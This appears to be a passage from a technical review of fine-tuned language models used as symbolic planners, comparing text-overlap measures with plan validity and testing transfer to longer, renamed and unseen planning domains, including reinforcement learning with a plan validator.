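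Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the original random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They also overwrote the model's representation of the taxi's position with another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of intersections, the model then usually chose the correct turn from the new position.

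The model made illegal turns because it lost track of its position on this map. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal activity, and when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can override it. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination, which is true of only 0.1% of the training data. Repeatedly strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. A map reconstructed from a model's output can therefore be incoherent even if the model's internal map is coherent.

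Beckmann and colleagues also found better evidence of foresight than the classifiers on GPT-J provide. The model has an internal "compass" that represents the direction of the destination. When they turned the compass, the taxi went the new way. When they removed it, the turns remained legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. This foresight is modest, since the model represents a direction and not a route, but it does affect the next token. The result of removing the compass also means that legal moves and progress toward the goal depend on separate mechanisms, so a model can lose one without losing the other.

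The models trained on the two kinds of shortest route also had a compass, but hardly any map. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections passed the 90% test, and the models completed almost no routes when detours were frequent. The amount of data is probably not the main reason. The model trained with altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many training routes as the other shortest-route model, but its map was little better. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a model trained on artificial games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

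Most fine-tuned planners learn from a classical planner's solutions, which rarely include detours and so resemble the shortest routes. They may therefore handle their own mistakes as badly as these models handled detours. Emami and colleagues' training data are an exception because they use random walks.

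## The measured gap on problems like those seen in training

Two early experiments measured both how well a model had learned the wording of plans and how many of its plans worked. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni tracked token accuracy and planning validity while training Teriyaki, and Pallagani and colleagues scored Plansformer's plans for text overlap and validity. Both experiments used new test problems of the same kind as the training problems, which is the easiest case for a fine-tuned planner. The results date from 2022 and early 2023, so the percentages don't show what current models can do.

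### Token accuracy and validity during training

Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni saved a copy of their model at five points in training, between 500 and 8,000 examples of the task with bundled actions. Each copy generated plans for the 876 validation problems, and VAL checked the plans. OpenAI's training service reported token accuracy on the same validation set every few training steps.

Token accuracy was already "very high" after 500 examples, but validity rose much more slowly. According to Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni's 2023 version, 27% of the plans were valid after 1,000 examples and 95% after 8,000.

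These results are consistent with each action having an independent chance of error. Plans for this task have about 11 actions, so 27% validity means about one action in nine is wrong, and 95% validity means about one in 200. If an action takes 20 tokens and a wrong action has one wrong token, token accuracy is already 99.4% when validity is 27%. From there, each doubling of the training data cut the errors per action by almost two thirds on average, so the rise in validity can be explained without a sudden change in the model.

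After training on 500 examples, the model still often ignored conditional effects, so its plans failed when an earlier turn had also moved another joint. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni did not count these mistakes. Plans that ran over the token limit were too rare to explain many of the failures.

By the end of training, most plans accounted for these indirect movements, which the model had to infer from the examples. This is good evidence that training on wording can produce logical coherence, at least for one task and with thousands of examples.

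### Head starts

Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni then trained two models on the task that treats grasping, rotating and releasing as separate actions. One started from GPT-3 and the other from the finished model for bundled actions.

| Task | Starting model | Examples of this task | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled actions | GPT-3 | 1,000 | 27% |
| Bundled actions | GPT-3 | 8,000 | 95% |
| Separate actions | GPT-3 | 1,000 | 32.5% |
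| Separate actions | model for bundled actions | 1,000 | 95.2% |
| Separate actions | model for bundled actions | 2,000 | 98.8% |

Training on the first task beforehand gave the model a 63-percentage-point advantage after 1,000 examples of the second, although it had seen 9,000 solved problems in total. Familiarity with the format probably explains little of this advantage, because GPT-3 had reached a very high token accuracy on the first task within 500 examples. More likely, the model had already learned how turning one link moves the others, which is the same in both tasks. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni did not test what carried over, but they found that the new model could no longer solve problems with bundled actions.

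They had expected the task with separate actions to be harder, because its plans are about twice as long. But after 1,000 examples, the model that started from GPT-3 did slightly better on it than the first model had on bundled actions. By the same arithmetic as before, it got about one action in 20 wrong, compared with one in nine for the first model. Each separate action may be easier to get right because it changes less than a bundled one. With only one training run for each task, the difference could also be due to random variation in training.

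Pallagani and colleagues also found that training a model on Blocksworld first helped it solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which disks move between three pegs. A model trained only on the puzzle wrote valid plans 85% of the time, compared with 97% for a model trained on Blocksworld first. The Blocksworld training doubled the total number of training examples, and in both domains only the top disk or block can move.

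Results also depend on which model is fine-tuned. Pallagani and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same Blocksworld plans with the same settings. T5, originally trained on ordinary text, reached 32% validity, while CodeT5, originally trained on computer code, reached 90%. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni also tried Llama models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than GPT-3, and none could reliably solve their robot problems. Capitanelli's doctoral thesis, *Keep the planner in the loop* (2024), reports that models small enough to run locally could not solve planning problems consistently.

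### The gap that remained

The table shows the results on the 1,000 test problems.

| Task | Planner | Valid plans | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled actions | Teriyaki | 95.5% | 11.0 |
| Bundled actions | Probe | 98.6% | 11.1 |
| Separate actions | Teriyaki | 94.0% | 19.2 |
| Separate actions | Probe | 98.6% | 22.1 |

Teriyaki was 3.1 points behind Probe on one task and 4.6 on the other. If Probe could solve every test problem, as Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni state elsewhere, the gaps are 4.5 and 6 points.

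The two planners also fail in different ways. Every plan that Probe produced was valid, and when it failed, it gave no plan. When Teriyaki fails, it usually gives a plan that doesn't work, so a user has to check every plan it produces.

For separate actions, the model solved 94.0% of the problems, down from 98.8% in validation. That drop is too large to be chance with samples of this size, and Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni don't explain it. For bundled actions, the two scores are within a point of each other.

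Teriyaki's plans for separate actions were 13.5% shorter on average than Probe's, although Teriyaki had learned from Probe's plans. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni describe them in the 2023 version as "more original", whereas the plans for bundled actions were almost identical to Probe's. A comparison with Probe's text would therefore have underrated many valid plans. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni suggest that the training rewards shorter texts. Greedy decoding may also shorten the plans. Probe's plans contain unnecessary detours, and if these vary from plan to plan, a detour will seldom be the most probable continuation.

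One informal test raises doubts about what the model had learned. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni used only the first action of each plan, then gave the model the new state and asked for another plan. In principle this should work, because the state and the goal contain everything a planner needs, but the model fell into loops, such as centring the object on one joint, then on another, and so on. When the model writes a whole plan, its earlier actions are part of its input, and it seems to depend on them to stick to one approach.

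This does not prove that the model was merely continuing a familiar text. The training data may have included few problems that start from a state in the middle of a plan. A satisficing planner can also loop if it replans after each action, because its new plan may begin by undoing the last action.

### Text overlap as a predictor of validity

Pallagani and colleagues trained a separate version of Plansformer for each of four domains and compared them with four general models that they had not fine-tuned on plans. They tested each version on 3,600 new problems in its own domain. The table gives averages over the four domains. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference plan that reappears in the model's text.

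| Model | ROUGE-L recall | BLEU | Valid | Incomplete or wrong | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 0.93 | 0.89 | 83.64% | 16.18% | 0.19% |
| Codex | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.15% | 0% | 99.85% |
| CodeT5 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0% |
| T5 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.25% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, came second on both text measures. Its recall was most of the way to Plansformer's, but only 0.15% of its plans were valid. CodeT5 had much less overlap and slightly more valid plans (0.6%), though that difference is too small to matter much. High overlap correctly identified the one model that could plan, but the overlap scores weren't a useful guide to how far the others were from being able to.

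The last two columns divide the invalid plans into two classes. Pallagani and colleagues call a plan "incomplete/wrong" if its actions are partly in the correct order, and "failed" if the domain's rules make the whole plan an impossible sequence. Plansformer produced almost no failed plans, which they take as a sign that it had learned which sequences are possible.

The other rows make this doubtful, because GPT-2 and CodeT5 had no failed plans. For one Blocksworld problem, CodeT5 wrote a few actions and then fragments of the rules from its prompt, such as "not clear x, not handempty". Since none of its plans counted as failed, this text must have counted as incomplete or wrong. That class therefore includes both nearly correct plans and gibberish. It also combines executable plans that stop short of the goal with plans that break a rule halfway.

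When Pallagani and colleagues trained a single model on all four domains, the share of valid plans in Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms, fell only from 83% to 78%, but the share of failed plans rose from 0.4% to 15%. Two models with similar shares of valid plans can thus fail in very different ways.

The text measures also give conflicting results for the four single-domain versions. The ROUGE-L score in the table combines recall with precision, the share of the model's text that matches the reference.

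| Domain | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Valid | Valid and as short as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.98 | 0.90 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 0.97 | 0.95 | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Grippers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 83.0% | 69.5% |
| Driverlog (drivers, trucks and packages) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 76.6% | 52.6% |

The domains rank Hanoi, Grippers, Blocksworld, Driverlog by BLEU, but Blocksworld ranks first by validity. The combined ROUGE-L score gives the same order as validity, although ROUGE-L recall alone would put Hanoi ahead of Blocksworld. With only four domains, one measure could match the validity order by chance.

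Part of the disagreement comes from valid plans that differ from the reference. The reference plans are as short as possible, so any longer plan must differ from them. In Driverlog, 24% of the model's plans were valid but longer than necessary, compared with under 2% in Blocksworld, so some of Driverlog's low overlap comes from alternative solutions rather than mistakes.

### Text measures and newer models

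Armony and colleagues have since compared text and planning measures on much newer models, without fine-tuning them. They tested one set of models between March and July 2025 and another between June and September 2026. One of their measures compares each action in a generated plan with the closest valid plan. An action scores 1 if it is in the same position in the valid plan, 0.5 if it is in a different position, and less if it matches only partly. The plan's score is the average of its action scores.

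Armony and colleagues' overall averages for 2026 need caution. When the Blocksworld problems were in English with one worked example, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had identical results on every measure, and none produced a valid plan. The same three models solved 90% to 100% of these problems when the prompt was in PDDL. This points to a fault in the English prompts or in the program that read the answers. Armony and colleagues also report that most invalid plans fail at the first action, but the same fault probably inflates that share. They left out about a third of the 16,000 planned runs because those runs produced no usable plan.

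The PDDL prompts give a clearer comparison. In the Satellite domain, the task is to plan observations by satellites.

| Domain | Model | Match with the reference | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | GPT 6 Sol | 0.32 | 100% |
| Satellite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 99% |
| Satellite | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.25 | 81% |
| Satellite | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.39 | 0% |
| Blocksworld | GPT 6 Sol | 0.99 | 100% |
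| Blocksworld | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.92 | 90% |
| Blocksworld | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.91 | 20% |

In Satellite, Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans matched the reference plans better than GPT 6 Sol's did, but none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans were valid, while all of GPT 6 Sol's were. In Blocksworld, two models matched the reference plans almost equally well but differed by 70 points in validity.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans probably stopped too early. The measure averages over the actions a plan contains, so it doesn't penalise a plan for leaving actions out. Armony and colleagues also calculate a combined score that penalises plans of the wrong length. In Satellite, Gemini 3.8 Flash gets 0.06 on this score, against 0.98 for GPT 6 Sol.

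Armony and colleagues recommend the combined score because it correlates more strongly with their other measures (0.63) than validity does (0.60). But the combined score itself depends on VAL's validity check. A valid plan's score depends only on how its length compares with the shortest possible plan, and only invalid plans lose points for differing from a reference plan. Several of the other measures also give higher scores to plans that resemble a reference plan. The correlation is therefore not evidence that wording alone predicts validity.

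Text measures have the same weakness when applied to the 2025 models. On Logistics and three-block Blocksworld problems, plans from OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the reference almost equally well, at 0.75 and 0.76, but 74% of o3-mini's plans were valid and only 46% of Claude's. Most of the difference came from plans that were executable but did not reach the goal, since 74% of o3-mini's plans and 69% of Claude's were executable.

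Armony and colleagues also tested whether invalid plans were close to valid ones. A program moved actions from the start of a plan to the end, swapped object names consistently throughout, and kept the part that best matched a reference plan. For the 2025 models, this raised the number of valid plans by 27.6% on problems that need two actions, but by only 2.5% on those that need eight. So some of the short failed plans were correct solutions with the wrong names or in the wrong order, but few of the longer ones were.

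## The measured gap on longer, renamed and unfamiliar problems

Teriyaki and Plansformer were tested on new problems of the same kind as their training problems, and a model can do well on those by recombining familiar stretches of plans. Later experiments tested fine-tuned planners on problems with longer plans, domains absent from the training data, or new names for actions and objects, and the planners often lost most or all of their ability to produce valid plans. A classical planner needs no adjustment for any of these changes, although it may take more time to find a longer plan.

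### Longer plans and more blocks

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains. They wrote the rules, problems and plans in English instead of PDDL, and every training plan had 3 to 16 actions. They tested on 200 problems per domain with plans in the same range, and on another 200 per domain that required 17 to 32 actions.

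| Domain | Valid, 3–16 actions | Valid, 17–32 actions | Executable, 17–32 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 98.5% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| Logistics | 100% | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Barman | 100% | 25.0% | 43.5% |
| Depots | 98.5% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Driverlog | 100% | 31.0% | 50.7% |
| Grippers | 99.0% | 50.5% | 76.0% |
| Satellite | 99.0% | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| Child-snack | 100% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

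Huang and colleagues report an average validity of 99.3% on the shorter plans and 34.8% on the longer ones. More than half of the longer plans contained an illegal action, and roughly a tenth contained only legal actions but missed the goal.

Compounding errors cannot explain a drop this large. Suppose the shorter plans average 10 actions and the longer ones 25, about the middle of each range. The 99.3% validity on the shorter plans then means that about one action in 1,400 is wrong. At that rate, 98% of the longer plans would be valid. The actual figure implies about one wrong action in 24, so the model became far less reliable at each step.

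Longer plans usually come with more objects and a longer prompt, which could also make each step harder. To test the effect of length, Huang and colleagues supplied the first 15 actions of a correct plan, so that the rest was no longer than the plans in training. A version that also wrote out the goal and the state changes did best. Its validity rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, still far below its 98.7% on the shorter problems. Much of the difficulty seems to be working out the current state from the 15 actions.

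Performance held up best on Child-snack, where the task is to make sandwiches for children with and without allergies. Huang and colleagues found that the model handled the allergies well but often left out some of the children. However, a plan whose only fault is leaving a child unfed is still executable, and only 1% of the Child-snack plans were executable but invalid. Most of the failed plans must therefore also have contained an illegal action.

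Emami and colleagues found a similar decline when they added blocks. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open 9-billion-parameter model, on Blocksworld problems with 3 to 5 blocks, and at least 97% of its plans for new problems of that size reached the goal. They then tested it on problems with 6 to 10 blocks. They had trained one version on a classical planner's plans, another on random walks through legal moves, and a third on random walks that never returned to an earlier state.

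| Blocks | Planner's plans: executable | Planner's plans: goal reached | Random walks: executable | Random walks: goal reached | Walks without returns: executable | Walks without returns: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 59% | 72% | 0% | 53% | 53% |
| 7 | 40% | 31% | 60% | 0% | 30% | 28% |
| 8 | 23% | 14% | 55% | 0% | 14% | 6% |
| 9 | 16% | 6% | 51% | 0% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 58% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

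These are averages over three training runs, and the runs varied widely. For the version trained on the planner's plans, the share of six-block goals reached had a standard deviation of 27 points.

The version trained on ordinary random walks wrote executable plans most often but never reached a goal. Its training walks had only two to five actions, and the goal was the state in which the walk ended. If the model had learned to stop after so few actions, it would have had few chances to break a rule and could not have rebuilt most towers of six or more blocks. Short plans may therefore partly explain why so many of its plans were executable.

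### Legal plans that go nowhere

Huang and colleagues also tested their model on two domains absent from its training data, the Towers of Hanoi and Storage. The prompts explained the rules of each. None of the model's plans was valid, and only 35% of the Hanoi plans and 1% of the Storage plans were executable.

They then trained further versions on modified text. For one version, they shuffled the order of the rules and facts in each description so that the model could not rely on their positions. Other versions combined shuffling with extra writing. One wrote each action's preconditions before it and its effects after it, and another repeated the goal and counted down the remaining actions.

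Besides validity and executability, Huang and colleagues calculated how often a plan would end at the goal if every action took effect whether or not its preconditions held. The table shows the averages for the two new domains.

| Training text | Valid | Executable | Goal reached if preconditions are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 20.1% | 63.5% |
| Shuffled | 0% | 75.5% | 25.5% |
| Shuffled, with state changes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
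| Shuffled, with goal and countdown | 5.5% | 53.4% | 27.0% |

The figures are not exact. The last two in the second row add up to 101%, which is impossible if no plan was both executable and successful.

The original model often wrote actions that would have produced the goal, but the plans broke the rules. With written state changes, each action fit the current state better and every plan obeyed the rules, but none reached the goal. In the 2025 conference version of the work, Huang and colleagues say that such written reasoning mainly improves "local coherence". They suggest that a model writing from left to right tends to produce actions that agree with the preceding text rather than actions that lead to a goal many steps away.

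The 100% is also less impressive than it sounds, because even a pointless plan counts as executable if it has more than three legal actions. In the Towers of Hanoi, a plan could meet this standard just by moving the smallest disk back and forth, which is always legal.

Written state changes did not help with longer plans in familiar domains. Validity was 29.5% with them and 35.0% with shuffling alone. The countdown reduced validity to 12.1%. Huang and colleagues found that the model tended to estimate the number of remaining actions within the range it had seen in training, even when the problem needed more.

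The validity scores of zero are based on one plan per problem. When Huang and colleagues sampled five plans per problem from the original model and counted a problem as solved if any of them worked, the model solved 12.2% of the problems in the new domains. It could therefore produce some valid plans there, but they were not its most probable ones.

Belcamino and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller open model that they fine-tuned on ten domains. It wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none of the 500 problems in two others, Rover and Briefcase. The failed plans had correct syntax, and their actions had the right kinds of arguments and seldom violated a precondition, but the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. This description comes from inspecting the plans and VAL's output, not from a measured rate of executability.

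Producing legal actions in an unfamiliar domain is still a form of transfer. The model may have learned to read preconditions from the domain file in the prompt. It may also have seen Rover or Briefcase in its general training, since both are public.

### Marking a mistake without repairing it

A model that could notice an illegal action might be able to replace it. Huang and colleagues trained some versions to do this by inserting mistakes into the reference plans. Each mistake was an action from later in the plan, followed by the marker "WRONG" and then the correct action.

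To test whether the model had learned to recognise mistakes, the researchers inserted the same kind of mistake into long plans and compared the probabilities of the marker and of a new line. Across four versions, recall was 97% to 99% and precision 88% to 91%, so the model missed few mistakes and raised few false alarms. But the training did not increase the share of long plans that were valid, which was 32.6% with the training and 35.0% without it.

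The inserted mistakes may have been easier to recognise than the model's own, since they were exactly the kind it had trained on. Correction failed in one of the model's own Blocksworld plans. The model correctly took the blue block off the black one and put it on the table. It should have moved the black block next, but it wrote "unstack the blue block from on top of the yellow block", marked this as wrong, then wrote and marked the same action again. After two more marked mistakes, it wrote the action a third time and left it unmarked, although the blue block was still on the table. The plan never moved the green block, which was also in the way. Marking an action as wrong did not help the model find a better one, and in this plan the model did not even mark the mistake consistently.

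Emami and colleagues found a comparable mismatch inside their models. A simple classifier could distinguish legal from illegal next actions almost perfectly from a model's internal activity, and it still did well on problems with 6 to 10 blocks. The probabilities the model gave these actions were much less reliable. In test cases with 3 to 5 blocks, the version trained on the planner's Blocksworld plans rated every legal action more probable than every illegal one only 9% of the time, compared with 80% for the version trained on random walks.

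Next-token training can produce this mismatch because it rewards a model for giving a high probability to the reference plan's next action, not to every legal action. Random walks include many legal moves that a planner's plans leave out because they aren't useful. But Emami and colleagues took all these measurements from plans without illegal actions, so the results don't show whether a model still encodes the information when it makes a mistake. Their classifiers were also much less accurate at identifying which block was on which than at detecting whether the hand was empty, so the models may have encoded the state incompletely.

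### New names and new formatting

Huang and colleagues tested the model on obfuscated versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. In the obfuscated Blocksworld, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and a block on top of another block became an object that "craves" another object. The rules were the same, and the prompt stated them in full. The model had trained on both domains under their usual names, but none of its plans for the obfuscated versions was valid or even executable.

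The model scored 0% on the obfuscated Blocksworld problems because it often ignored the new vocabulary and wrote ordinary Blocksworld actions, such as "put down object 1", even when Huang and colleagues supplied the first action in the new vocabulary. These actions often formed an executable plan for some Blocksworld problem, but their objects did not match those in the prompt. The plans were therefore fluent by the standard of the training text but useless for the problem. Because the plans used names that did not exist in the obfuscated domain, the 0% score is weak evidence of whether the model could have tracked the state under the new names.

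Belcamino and colleagues renamed training problems as well as test problems, replacing every name with a symbol such as "a_0" or "p_3". Each name kept the same symbol within a problem, but the symbols changed from one problem to the next. During training, the share of renamed problems rose gradually from none to all. In a separate experiment, they kept the names but removed the time stamps, the brackets and the closing END from the plans. A program restored them before VAL checked the model's output.

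The table gives validity on 100 test problems per domain. The first three columns of figures show the ordinary model's results over three epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Domain | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | Renamed | Compact format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 84% | 95% | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Floor-tile | 99% | 95% | 100% | 93% | 73% |
| Blocksworld | 96% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 4% |
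| Child-snack | 80% | 89% | 91% | 90% | 95% |
| Spanner | 58% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Satellite | 6% | 10% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Maintenance | 86% | 94% | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| Parking | 10% | 50% | 56% | 45% | 62% |
| Transport | 27% | 79% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| Miconic | 74% | 90% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Average | 62.0% | 75.2% | 82.9% | 71.4% | 72.2% |

Belcamino and colleagues take the two lower averages as evidence that the model depends strongly on the surface of the text. But renaming and the compact format each did little harm in most domains and almost destroyed the model's performance in one. Maintenance accounts for most of the loss from renaming, and average validity in the other nine domains fell by only about 2 points, from 81.2% to 79.3%. Blocksworld accounts for most of the loss in the compact format, and the average for the other nine domains again fell by about 2 points.

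The fall in Blocksworld validity to 4% is hard to interpret, because validity was unstable even when the format stayed the same. It went from 96% after one epoch to 50% after two and 90% after three. These swings are too large to be chance in a test of 100 problems. Belcamino and colleagues suspect an interaction between the next-token loss and validity. The average loss over ten domains can keep falling while the model gets worse at one of them. They trained each version only once, so a second run in the compact format might have given a very different result for Blocksworld.

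The compact format also removed the time stamps, which may have been useful. They don't affect which actions are correct, but they give the model a running count of the actions it has written.

### Competing explanations

Belcamino and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught their model patterns specific to each domain. The failures in new domains fit this conclusion, as do the ordinary Blocksworld actions that Huang and colleagues' model wrote for obfuscated problems. But the patterns cannot consist only of familiar words, because Belcamino and colleagues' model still solved every Blocksworld test problem when the names changed from problem to problem. It had to work out what each symbol meant from the domain file, although the arrangement of the file may have helped it recognise the domain.

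Belcamino and colleagues also acknowledge that their renaming both removed the meanings of the names and prevented any name from keeping the same role across problems. Either change could have caused the collapse in Maintenance. Tokenisation is another possible factor, because renaming and compact formatting both alter how the text divides into tokens. But its effect would have to differ greatly between domains, since Blocksworld improved under renaming while Maintenance fell to zero.

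Other experiments suggest that meaningful names do help. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained a Llama-3 model with written reasoning and feedback from a validator, which raised its rate of valid plans to 94% on Blocksworld and 64% on an obfuscated version. The two domains have the same structure, so the names probably account for much of the difference. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested a general model without planning-specific training on 40 Blocksworld problems, and its rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% when the same problems were renamed.

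Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, explain why arbitrary names can make learning inefficient. There are 40,320 ways to assign eight names to eight objects, all describing the same problem. The facts can also appear in any order. A classical planner treats these versions alike, but an ordinary transformer has to learn from examples that the differences don't matter.

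The models may also have been too small. The fine-tuned planners in these tests had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and some leading general models perform well on obfuscated problems, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. The general models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

The gap is less likely to come from a basic inability of transformers to track longer plans, at least in Blocksworld. Sarrof and colleagues proved that, under an idealised model of training, transformers can learn to verify Blocksworld plans with more steps and objects than those in training. But checking a plan is easier than finding one, and a model fine-tuned in practice may not learn a general method even where one exists.

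Belcamino and colleagues point out that ten training domains may be too few for a model to learn planning in general. They also tested only two new domains, and describe their 0% result as strong evidence of a gap in their setting rather than a conclusion about fine-tuning as a whole. Reinforcement learning did not change that result, although it helped Huang and colleagues' model somewhat.

### Planners that did transfer

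Some learned planners have succeeded on larger problems or in new domains, but most of them are not fine-tuned language models. In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) compared several learned planners on problems with more objects than any in training. In Blocksworld, for example, the training problems had 4 to 7 blocks and the larger ones had 9 to 17.

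Plansformer and PlanGPT, a transformer trained from scratch to write plans, solved none of the larger problems. Both were at a disadvantage because Plansformer had trained on only one of the four domains, Blocksworld, and PlanGPT had very small training sets. The table compares them with Fritzsche and colleagues' transformers, which learned to process a problem the same way after its objects were renamed, and with Gupta and colleagues' own models, which predict the next state instead of the next action.

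| Domain | Plansformer and PlanGPT | Fritzsche and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0% | 13% | 50% |
| Gripper | 0% | 79% | 42% |
| VisitAll | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gupta and colleagues' models had substantial help from a program. At each step, the program listed every state that a legal action could reach and chose the one closest to the model's prediction. It kept track of the state and ruled out illegal actions, so the model only had to predict states that led towards the goal.

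Long plans are also less of an obstacle if the model doesn't have to process all the earlier text. Futuhi and Sturtevant used their step-by-step method to solve Towers of Hanoi problems with up to 20 disks. The shortest solution for 20 disks has more than a million moves. As in Blocksworld, the transformer followed a known procedure.

A transformer can also learn the rules of a domain without being able to apply them reliably over long sequences. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), standard transformers did poorly on action sequences longer than those in training. But when the researchers used short sequences to extract explicit action rules from the trained transformers, planning with those rules worked every time.

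The clearest success on entirely new domains comes from a model that receives no names. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) describes each action and fact by its role, such as which actions produce it and which need it. Picking up a ball before dropping it then has the same description as a passenger boarding a lift before leaving it. The model is a neural network that operates on graphs instead of text and chooses only among legal actions.

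They trained it on seven domains at a time and tested it on the eighth. It solved an average of 22.6% of large problems in the unfamiliar domain, compared with 3.3% for choosing legal actions at random. A version that identified actions and facts by name did not transfer to any new domain. Seven domains were therefore enough for some transfer, given a suitable representation and a program to enforce the rules, so the number of domains probably does not fully explain Belcamino and colleagues' 0%.

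The results still varied, with 68% in VisitAll and between 4% and 29% in the other domains. Mangannavar and colleagues suggest that a model that ignores names may be unable to tell trucks from airplanes in Logistics, where the two have almost identical rules but different jobs.

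## Training and checking against validity instead of wording

Most of the learned planners that coped with larger or unfamiliar problems had a program to enforce the rules. A validator can similarly help a fine-tuned planner by scoring its plans during training, checking the states it writes down, or rejecting illegal actions as it writes them. If training on wording causes most of the failures, using a validator in these ways should prevent most of them.

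### Rewarding plans that work

Belcamino and colleagues used VAL for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own plans and training makes the plans with higher rewards more probable. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a domain file and a problem and writes three plans. It picks tokens partly at random, so the plans can differ.
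2. A program converts the plans to VAL's format, and VAL simulates them.
3. A valid plan earns 1, a legal plan that misses the goal earns 0.1, a plan that breaks a precondition earns −0.1, and a syntax error or any other failure earns 0.
4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards for their group more probable and the others less probable.

The size of the adjustment depends on a plan's "advantage". *SOLE-R1* (2026), which applies GRPO to robot learning, gives the usual formula:

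```
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

This calculation does not use the reference plan, so a valid plan gets the full reward whatever its wording. The table applies the formula to three possible groups.

| Plans in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| one valid, one misses the goal, one breaks a precondition | 1, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.39, −0.49, −0.91 |
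| one misses the goal, two break a precondition | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |
| all three break a precondition | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last row shows why Belcamino and colleagues needed a supervised start. If all the plans in a group fail in the same way, the model learns nothing from them, and a model that has never trained on plans produces mostly such groups. So they began with a model that had trained for one epoch on reference plans in the compact format without time stamps, and that already wrote valid plans 51.9% of the time. *SLoSa* (2026) and *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which train robot planners with GRPO, also start with easier problems and move on to harder ones.

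The second row shows a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. When no plan in a group is valid, a legal plan that does not reach the goal is reinforced as strongly as a valid plan would be in a mixed group. On problems the model rarely solves, training may therefore teach it mainly to follow the rules. Unreadable text also gets a higher reward than a plan with a violated precondition. *SLoSa* avoids this by giving format errors the lowest reward, −1.

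After one epoch of reinforcement learning, 78.1% of the plans for familiar domains were valid. The table compares this model with the supervised ones.

| Domain | Ordinary format, 1 epoch | Ordinary format, 3 epochs | Compact format, 3 epochs | Compact format, 1 epoch plus rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 96% | 90% | 4% | 92% |
| Satellite | 6% | 16% | 16% | 34% |
| Parking | 10% | 56% | 62% | 14% |
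| Transport | 27% | 84% | 88% | 91% |
| Average of all ten | 62.0% | 82.9% | 72.2% | 78.1% |

Belcamino and colleagues say that the rewards almost fully undid the damage the compact format had done in Blocksworld, where validity was 92% instead of 4%. However, the 4% comes from the model with three epochs of supervised training, while reinforcement learning started from the model with one epoch, whose Blocksworld score they don't report. That score may already have been high, since the ordinary model reached 96% after one epoch, so the rewards may have preserved an ability that further supervised training would have destroyed. Blocksworld also accounts for the rewarded model's whole advantage over the model with three epochs of compact training. In the other nine domains, the rewarded model averages 76.6%, against 79.8% for the supervised one.

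The same caution applies to Parking, where the rewards seem to have hurt performance. The ordinary model solved only 10% of Parking problems after one epoch, so the rewarded model may have started low and never improved. That would be expected if most of its groups contained no valid plan. Satellite is better evidence that the rewards help, because no supervised version scored above 16%.

The rewards reduced the number of epochs needed, but not the total training time. Validity reached 80.1% after half an epoch, but an epoch took about five times as long as a supervised one because the model had to write three plans for every problem. The rewards also reduced the data needed, since training after the supervised start doesn't require reference plans from a classical planner.

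On the two new domains, Rover and Briefcase, the rewarded model still scored 0%. Like the supervised models, it wrote mostly legal actions that looped or wandered.

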